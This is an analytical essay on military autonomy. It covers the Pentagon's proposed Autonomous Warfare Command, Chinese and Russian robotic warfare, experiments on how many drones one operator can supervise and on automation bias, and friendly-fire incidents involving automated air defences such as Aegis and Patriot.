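Congress has been more willing to create an organisation than to fund it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new combatant command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Yet the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, and his House counterpart, Mike Rogers, had warned against such a large change without a clear strategy for ethical and operational oversight, according to The Cipher Brief.

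Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, in the speech where he complained that war was changing faster than the Pentagon could support it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine is "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". He wanted to bring together soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move funding decisions closer to front-line units. All of this concerns how quickly a force improves its equipment.

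A memo that the project's leaders sent out on 30 November also did not mention reaction time. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they described the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", adapting them and "winning the cost exchange". The last phrase means making an enemy spend more on stopping a weapon than the weapon cost. A remotely piloted drone can do that as well as an autonomous one, if it can reach its target.

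Under the memo, the project had until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces and tell them to create career fields for robotics, and until 31 December to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress. The Pentagon was to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had if Congress did not act. Money may be a bigger obstacle, because the funds to start the command were to come from the reconciliation bill. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in late October that the bill's passage was in doubt.

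The new career fields would give the armed forces more operators, which will help to test the argument from numbers. If the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons just as much once these people finish training, a shortage of operators was probably not its main reason for wanting them. For now the Pentagon is pursuing both more operators and weapons that act alone.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

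Chinese military writers have argued more boldly than most American officials that faster attacks push armed forces towards autonomous weapons. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligentized" warfare was on the horizon, meaning war in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. This is the stage after "informationized" warfare, which depends on networks and data.

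The best-known Chinese version of the argument comes from Chen Hanghui, of the People's Liberation Army's command college for ground forces. The American analyst Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that he expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds and people have to hand most decisions to machines. Adams had made a very similar prediction 16 years earlier. Chen, too, was a scholar making a forecast, and other Chinese writers want commanders to keep setting the aims while machines carry them out. The government itself does not say in the white paper that machines should decide when to fire.

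China's leaders may also want more automation because they doubt their own officers. The country's military press has complained for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or handle surprises. The Chinese army has not fought a large war since 1979. Software that assesses a battle and proposes a plan could therefore appeal to these leaders even when officers have plenty of time to decide. This motive would explain China's interest in decision-support systems better than its interest in autonomous weapons.

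The most striking Chinese evidence on numbers is a January 2026 state television report featuring military researchers who were working on swarms and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. "Control" could mean anything from drawing an area on a map and sending the swarm there to approving each attack. At 15 seconds for each decision, approving 200 targets would take 50 minutes. Even if only one drone in ten found a target at about the same time, the last would wait five minutes. For a swarm to attack all at once, the soldier would therefore have to approve targets in groups, or the drones would have to attack without approval.

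The Chinese authorities chose to broadcast this demonstration, so it is better evidence of what they want rivals to believe than of what a unit could do under fire. But it suggests that China takes the ratio of drones to operators seriously and sees a low number of operators as something to boast about.

### Lost links in Russia and Germany

In the mid-2010s Russian officials talked of making about 30 per cent of the country's military equipment robotic by 2025. Russia did not reach that target with the robot tanks it was showing at the time. One of these, the Uran-9, carries a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and Russia tested it in Syria. At a Russian military conference in 2018, a researcher reported that operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it from only a few hundred metres away,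 although its designers had promised several kilometres.

The Uran-9 gives a commander two reasons, unrelated to speed, to want more autonomy. First, a robot that stops when it loses its radio link is useless until the link returns, and the Uran-9 seems to have lost its link without much enemy interference. Second, an operator who has to stay within a few hundred metres of the robot is also within reach of enemy fire, so remote control did not fully provide the safety that justified using a robot. By the time Russia set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025, the war in Ukraine had given it much stronger reasons to worry about losing radio links.

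The German company Helsing advertises its HX-2 attack drone mainly as an answer to jamming. The drone has a range of up to 100 km, and Helsing says the drone can search for a target, recognise it again and attack it without a continuous data link. Helsing also makes the argument from numbers, saying that one person can control a swarm of these drones. Germany has bought the HX-2 for Ukraine and chosen it for its own army.

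According to the company, a person stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. This phrase covers two very different arrangements. If the operator approves a target while the link works and the drone then finishes the attack alone, the software is doing terminal guidance and the operator is in the loop. If the HX-2 found a new target after the link failed, nobody would be on the loop in any useful sense, because a person can't stop a drone that has lost contact. A buyer would need to know which of these the software permits, and that isn't clear from the company's phrase.

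### Why purchases lag behind plans

American officials have cited speed most clearly when discussing missile defence and cyberattacks. For programmes that have bought or tried to buy drones in bulk, they have cited mass, cost and adaptation. This is some evidence that fast attacks do not explain the whole move towards autonomy, but officials may choose their public arguments to win funding. Missile defence has its own budgets, and an official who wants money for drones has good reason to talk about the size of China's forces, which already worries Congress. Officials may also keep some reasons private, particularly if they expect voters to dislike machines that decide to kill.

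Armed forces can also mean what they write and still buy slowly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of what holds the US armed forces back. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, interviewed experts in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. He describes eight bottlenecks, including the technology itself, military culture, slow politics and bureaucracy, and a weakened industrial base. He finds that most military AI still helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

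Interviews can't show how much each barrier matters, and people who sell or develop drones may be inclined to blame bureaucracy. But Steckler's account fits Replicator, which had strong support at the top of the Pentagon and still missed its target. It also fits an older forecast from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its report *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warned that many American autonomy projects would never be completed, and that the armed forces would field others but rarely use them. Suppliers can be an obstacle too. The Cipher Brief reports that the AI company Anthropic kept limits on the military use of its Claude model, after which the Pentagon designated certain American AI firms as supply-chain risks.

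Steckler would keep testing and oversight but modernise them, partly because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust. If he is right, a force that skips tests to buy autonomous drones sooner may end up with drones that its own units won't use.

He expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most of the other obstacles, as leaders shorten reviews and units accept tools they would have refused in peacetime. Current purchases are therefore a poor guide to how much armed forces would let machines decide in such a war. Some limits would remain. To build autonomous drones in very large numbers, the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components, which don't yet exist. A war with China would increase demand for drones while cutting off some of their parts.

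## Experiments on people supervising many machines

Chinese state television has claimed that one soldier can control more than 200 drones. The number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling is called fan-out. It depends on how often each robot needs a person and for how long, and experimenters have measured both in simulators. Others have tested how carefully people check a machine's advice before acting on it. This matters just as much, because a person can supervise very many machines by approving whatever they propose without checking it.

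### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual formula, which the roboticists Olsen, Goodrich and Crandall developed for ground robots, uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring its performance back up.

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it works alone, the operator has time to help four others, so one person can handle five robots.

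To handle more robots, the operator must either help each one faster or leave each one alone for longer.

| Robots per person | Time each robot must work alone, if helping it takes 30 s | Time to help each robot, if it can work alone for 120 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 min | 30 s |
| 20 | 9.5 min | 6.3 s |
| 100 | 49.5 min | 1.2 s |
| 200 | 99.5 min | 0.6 s |

Nobody can understand a robot's problem and solve it in 0.6 seconds, so a fan-out of 200 requires a long neglect time. A robot that works alone for an hour and a half has to handle nearly everything that happens in that time by itself, so raising fan-out means delegating more to software.

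Lengthening the neglect time doesn't require delegating the decision to fire, since software that only flies and searches also lengthens it. But if a person must approve each attack, the neglect time ends whenever the drone finds something to attack, no matter how well it flies. Suppose a drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and a person needs 15 seconds to approve or refuse the attack. By the formula, one person could then supervise 41 drones and still decide on every attack. The number of drones is therefore a weak reason to delegate that decision when there are a few dozen per person, unless they all find targets at once, and a much stronger reason when there are hundreds.

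### Problems the operator doesn't notice

The formula assumes an ideal operator, who notices every problem immediately and never has two at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct it by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the operator in the first example can handle three robots, down from five.

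A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The correction fits the second case better, because the operator's time is lost then, while in the first case it is spent usefully on another vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected formula only as a more cautious upper limit, and it probably works well enough for that.

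They tested it on 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or trainees in a university officer programme. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, which it did seven times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. Participants worked with one of four displays:

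- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline on which the computer also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them
- a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator had not noticed, which accounted for 63 per cent of it in the easy session and 72 per cent in the hard one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the hard session's waiting times into the formula, predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display.

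The 36 per cent drop came from the operators with the veto. They were on the loop and had the least to do by hand, yet they still left drones waiting because they didn't realise anything was wrong. This matters for any plan that relies on a person to step in when a weapon makes a mistake, since people can't veto a mistake they haven't noticed. However, the experiment measured waiting, not how often people vetoed wrong shots or let them through. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays may also be due in good part to differences between the people.

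In other simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, the number of vehicles one person could control ranged from one to 12 for aircraft and from one to eight for ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did by themselves. Cummings and Guerlain's earlier study of people redirecting missiles in flight is one source for the higher estimates and for a rule of thumb that operators perform much worse once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that rule, the person who could in theory approve shots for 41 drones should have no more than 28.

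### One commander and a hundred robots

A far higher number comes from field trials in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise, in which a single commander carried out missions with a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones. The exercises took place at US Army urban combat training sites, so they involved real walls, weather and breakdowns.

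The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* reports that commanders of a swarm of more than 100 vehicles rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The researchers also used an algorithm to estimate total workload from five components. By this estimate, the commander often crossed the overload threshold but still completed the missions. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

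The commander's role explains most of this result. Adams told DroneDJ that commanders did not drive individual vehicles, because nobody could do that with so many. Instead, a commander picked a "play", a ready-made tactic for part of the swarm, and could make small adjustments to it. Software then worked out how the vehicles would carry it out, including which way each robot should turn and how it should get round obstacles.

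The commander also had help in at least some of the trials. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper by a team in the same programme, lists five human roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives and changed the plan during the mission, but "does not directly command the swarm". A ratio of 100 robots to one person therefore counts only the commander. The team attributes the field operations officer's role partly to the conditions of the experiment, including safety rules and short battery life. An army in combat could drop some of the safety rules, but would still need to change the robots' batteries.

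Earlier research had suggested that a hundred robots would be far too many. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in older studies, including her own early work, more ground robots meant more work for the operator and often worse results. Drones meet fewer obstacles than ground robots, which partly explains the difference. The more important reason is probably that the fan-out formula treats robots as independent, while a swarm commander gives orders to groups. According to the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), an operator's workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator has controls that work on the whole group.

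The OFFSET trials are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but hardly any evidence that one person can approve its attacks. An order to search a block of buildings covers a hundred drones as easily as ten. Approving attacks doesn't scale this way, because a hundred drones may find a hundred different targets, and each one could be a mistake. A few minutes of overload is tolerable when the drones are searching buildings, but if each decision about an attack takes 15 seconds, a person overloaded for three minutes misses 12 of them.

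### Cadets with seven seconds

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in an experiment on approval under time pressure. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft on a screen was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

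*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, in the cadets and in 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public had done the same task in 2022, and all were aged 25 or under with some university education. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. In the harder rounds, an important feature was completely hidden.

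The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include the rounds, about half of the total, in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the civilians' followed it.

The cadets were also better at the task to begin with. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. But the gap remains when the estimates adjust for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft is probably not the whole explanation.

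The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, meaning unwarranted distrust of a machine, and concludes that the cadets' training did nothing to reduce it. This result looks doubtful. The paper says it counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and it counts 516 such rounds for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520. The paper therefore seems to have included nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's right answer and there was nothing to change. If so, 44.4 per cent greatly overstates the cadets' distrust. The comparison of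 how often the groups followed wrong advice does not have this problem, because a person who switched from a right answer to a wrong one clearly followed the machine.

The civilians came from a much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results roughly matched. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

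These percentages include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them. People who did well in the practice rounds relied on it less. Those who got every round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of time. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed from the easier ones both in the time allowed and in how much of the aircraft was visible. The experiments therefore don't show how much worse people decide in seven seconds than in ten, let alone than in a minute.

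### Random advice about whom to kill

People defer to a machine much more when they can't check what it tells them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with a simulated drone strike, one with 135 people and a robot that was either in the laboratory or on a screen, the other with 423 people online. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

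When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. They reversed their decision to kill or spare in 62 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. The robot's advice was uninformed, so following it made people less accurate. In the rounds where it disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

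The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could make mistakes. How human it looked made little difference. People changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when a machine displayed its answer in a text box, compared with 68 per cent for a talking humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants' behaviour was more reasonable than the term suggests. When two independent judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to follow whoever is right more often. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, so by their own estimates they should have deferred to it. The ratings were wrong, but participants had almost no way to find out. The researchers never told them which answers had been right. Two judges who are each right 72 per cent of the time agree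 in about seven rounds out of 12, and the random robot agreed in about six, a difference too small to notice.

The participants made the mistake of assuming that a machine they knew nothing about was competent. Soldiers would have better grounds for that assumption, because armies normally test targeting systems before issuing them. Soldiers might therefore defer to a system even more readily, and they would be right to do so until it is used in conditions in which nobody has tested it.

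Participants in these experiments also had no deadline. They deferred to the robot because they were unsure of what they had seen. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had initially been 66 per cent confident, while those who gave in had been 49 per cent confident. An operator who takes over one of forty drones mid-flight and sees a blurred shape in the video is likely to feel unsure too. So even with plenty of time, that operator might not provide an independent check on the machine.

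### Advice about what lives are worth

In all these experiments, the machine gave advice on a matter of fact, such as whether an aircraft was hostile. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI makes human judgement more valuable depends on people deciding for themselves how bad each outcome would be. A field study suggests that advice can influence those decisions too.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about six million people in total, to sacrificing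 all the civilians, which would kill about four million.

After the assistant advised them to keep total deaths as low as possible, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answer. It then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 93 per cent of those who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of them returned to their original answer. The robot and human assistants were almost equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 per cent.

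Every cadet received both pieces of advice in the same order, so some might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. It is also reasonable to reconsider when a colleague raises a good point. But the result weakens the idea that a machine can supply the probabilities while the human supplies the values. When a decision-support system recommends a strike, the recommendation also implies that the strike's benefits outweigh its harms, and the officer who reads it may come to agree.

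Battle plans involve both facts and value judgements. In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that makes battle plans in a series of trials known as DASH. The trials concerned the speed of planning. A fair comparison with human planners would have to count the time staff spend checking each plan, as well as any unusable plans.

### What simulated targets leave out

Participants were not penalised for wrong answers. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey, and Cummings and Mitchell paid ten dollars an hour plus a $50 prize for the best performance. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might also make people more eager to share responsibility with a machine. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests that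 even imaginary deaths had some influence on their decisions.

Most participants were also students or members of the public. The West Point cadets are a better guide to how officers will behave, but they volunteered, had not yet commanded troops, and took part three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues want the test repeated with sergeants, officers in other services and people late in their careers. Older officers may be more suspicious of machines or less familiar with them.

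A less obvious difference is that the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After a few hundred correct recommendations, an operator has little reason to look hard at the next one. So although the cadets accepted only 8 per cent of the wrong recommendations, that share could well be higher with a good system, even though such a system would make far fewer errors.

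None of these experiments tested whether people can catch bad advice while supervising several drones. The people who received bad advice had no other task, and those who supervised several drones weren't assessed on catching it. An operator with many armed drones would have to do both, and supervising the drones would presumably make bad advice harder to catch.

### Training, warnings and pauses

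Training is the remedy armed forces mention most readily. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training works, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to attend. They knew more about AI than the civilians, but they were also more often men and more often students of science or engineering, and West Point had selected them for admission. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't identify the cause. A stronger test would train half of a class to question machine advice and compare it with the other half.

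Another remedy is to tell people how reliable a system is. In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice came with a note that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and the other half with a note that testing was still going on. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The note made hardly any difference to the young civilians, although it did influence the full sample of 9,000. The researchers had made both kinds of advice equally unreliable, so the people who paid attention to the note gained nothing from it. Such a note is useful only if it is true in the conditions where the operator is working, and a system tested in one place may do worse in another.

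General warnings seem less effective. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, most people followed the robot despite its warning that it could be wrong. However, the experiment had no group without the warning for comparison.

More advice from a computer can even make supervisors perform worse. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the people whose computer suggested ways to avoid busy periods became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing which drones needed them. In the hard session, they left drones waiting longer than people who had the same timeline display without the suggestions.

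Designers can also make people think before they accept the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. For decisions about force, Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Their own results cast some doubt on adding time to deliberate, because participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, and most still gave way. Deliberation probably helps more when people have something to examine, such as a second camera angle or the aircraft guide at West Point.

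Any pause also reduces fan-out. If a pause lengthens each approval from 15 seconds to 20, an operator can supervise 31 drones instead of the 41 in the earlier example. A force with too few operators would have to leave ten drones on the ground or drop the pause.

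## The record of automated air and missile defences

Air-defence crews have had to judge a computer's reading of real radar tracks since the 1980s. Some have killed airline passengers or allied pilots, whereas nobody died when a participant in those experiments took bad advice. Air defences are also the longest-serving weapons whose operators went from approving each shot to supervising a machine that fires by itself because attacks were so fast.

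SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey from a Swedish peace research institute, found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) still used that figure, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. SIPRI's count is broad enough to include a Soviet missile system from 1957, the oldest model on its list. At least 30 countries had defences with a supervised automatic mode in 2015, and these systems are probably closer to what most people imagine.

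### What the crew sets and what the machine does

According to SIPRI, the Phalanx gun's computer checks whether an object on the radar is coming closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within limits that the crew can adjust. In automatic mode, the gun fires at anything that passes all three checks, starting with the most urgent threat. The crew can order it to stop, but a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last mile to the ship in about five seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in under two.

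The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch on the automatic mode. The timing is important because guns of this kind rarely have "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, links the ship's radar to long-range missiles. The crew writes rules beforehand about which radar tracks count as threats, using criteria such as speed, height and course. In most modes a person still approves each launch. In the fully automatic mode, Aegis fires at every track that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. The US Navy reserves this mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles.

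Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, does similar work on land. Its computer sorts radar tracks into classes, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar). Two operators in a vehicle see the results on their screens and can approve each launch or let the computer fire at some classes by itself. SIPRI notes that the choice depends on what is coming and how soon it will arrive. Crews normally approve each launch against aircraft and use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

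SIPRI reports that Rapier, a British air-defence missile, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching. An operator supervising such a weapon in an automatic mode would have at most six seconds to notice a mistake and prevent the launch. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't answer its signal may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken radio. Crews therefore also load the expected routes of civilian and friendly aircraft, which helps as long as the aircraft keep to them.

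### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had just taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. SIPRI writes that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency, but the crew believed that a fighter was descending to attack them.

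The navy's investigators found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One sailor reported a military IFF signal that probably came from another aircraft, which was on the ground. Others called out falling altitudes, although the ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily. The investigators thought crew members had unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected.

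This is the usual example of human error with a machine that worked, and mostly a fair one. But the displays made the mistake easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending from changing numbers on a smaller screen.

The captain also had more than three times as long to decide as an officer would have to approve a single shot at the slower missile in the earlier calculation. People can become unreliable well before an attack is too fast for them to respond. That weakens the case for requiring a person to approve shots in a hurry, but it doesn't show that Aegis should have fired without approval. In automatic mode, it would have held fire only if the crew's rules excluded the airliner, and the same frightened crew could have loosened those rules.

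### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding a base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to the base, killing both crew members, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The operators believed it was flying straight at them and approved the launch.

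A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for Iraq, the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery had no data links to show it what other units could see. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it turned. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS complained that the air battles in training were unrealistic and that "all it trains you to do is just react".

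On 2 April another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to *Army of None*, a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the error began when the radar showed a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the computer fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

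In the first case, the crew was in the loop and approved what the computer proposed. In the second, according to Scharre, the people were on the loop and didn't realise that they had just removed the last obstacle to a launch. Requiring human approval would have helped in the second case, but it had not helped in the first, eleven days earlier.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and apparently stopped all of them. But it criticised the batteries for operating largely automatically, with operators who trusted the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

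Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is a low rate of error, about one in 20,000, but nearly one in five of the eleven targets in these figures (nine missiles and two jets) was friendly. When almost everything in the sky is harmless, even a very low error rate produces a number of false targets comparable to the number of real ones. The board wanted better identification and more operator involvement.

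CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures" (CNAS 2017). It published *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) criticised what he called undisciplined automation, meaning that designers had automated whatever they could without considering what was left for people to do. He also criticised the training, which drilled crews in set routines and didn't teach them to recognise when the computer was wrong.

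Hawley's findings count against the idea that automation lets an army manage with less skilled people. An operator who aims and fires by hand practises constantly, but a supervisor may watch the system work correctly for weeks and then have a minute to notice a false track. Supervising therefore takes more expertise and gives fewer chances to acquire it. The automation bias seen in laboratory experiments also affects crews with live missiles, and the Army's instruction to trust the system can only have strengthened it.

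### The *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 from the *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier it was escorting. Both aviators ejected safely. The jet was returning with others from an attack on the Houthis in Yemen, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship mistook it for an incoming missile and launched two interceptors. A second F/A-18 narrowly escaped, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how its crew felt the turbulence and watched an interceptor fall into the sea.

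The ships had entered the Red Sea a week earlier. Hours before the shooting they had launched their first attack on Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the navy's 152-page investigation, which blamed a rapid series of mistakes and an underlying long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The navy's summary, which SeaWaves reproduces, puts a lack of integrated training first among the causes. The navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

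The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called the incident preventable despite the constant threat of attack. They are probably right about the training. But a jet returning to its carrier flies towards the fleet, as an anti-ship missile does, so its course is a poor way to tell them apart. Any rule that a crew or computer can apply in seconds will have trouble distinguishing the two unless IFF works or someone has tracked which aircraft are due back.

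The *Gettysburg* incident resembles that of the *Vincennes* more than that of the Patriot battery near Karbala that shot down the other F/A-18, because the navy attributes it to misidentification by both people and equipment, not to a computer that fired against its crew's intentions. Although the navy had improved Aegis a great deal in the 36 years between the two incidents, a crew that expected an attack still mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat.

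### Friendly fire in 2026

CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. The incident is the worst confirmed case of friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran, but it may have nothing to do with automation.

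New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* raised the possibility that a Patriot missile battery shot down the three US F-15Es, as the phrase "air defences" would suggest. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* instead relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter did it. TWZ could not confirm the report independently but thought it consistent with the damage to one of the jets. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three losses as friendly fire without naming the weapon.

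If the Journal is right, one pilot fired on three allied aircraft. A former pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that pilots normally query the other aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly answer comes, go and look at it. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace and one had killed six American soldiers, so the Kuwaitis were on high alert, with many aircraft, missiles and drones in the air. Investigators were checking whether the identification equipment had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight plans.

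These are much the same conditions as on the *Gettysburg*, and a human pilot seems to have done no better. The case suggests that automated defences should be compared with people who have just as little time to decide.

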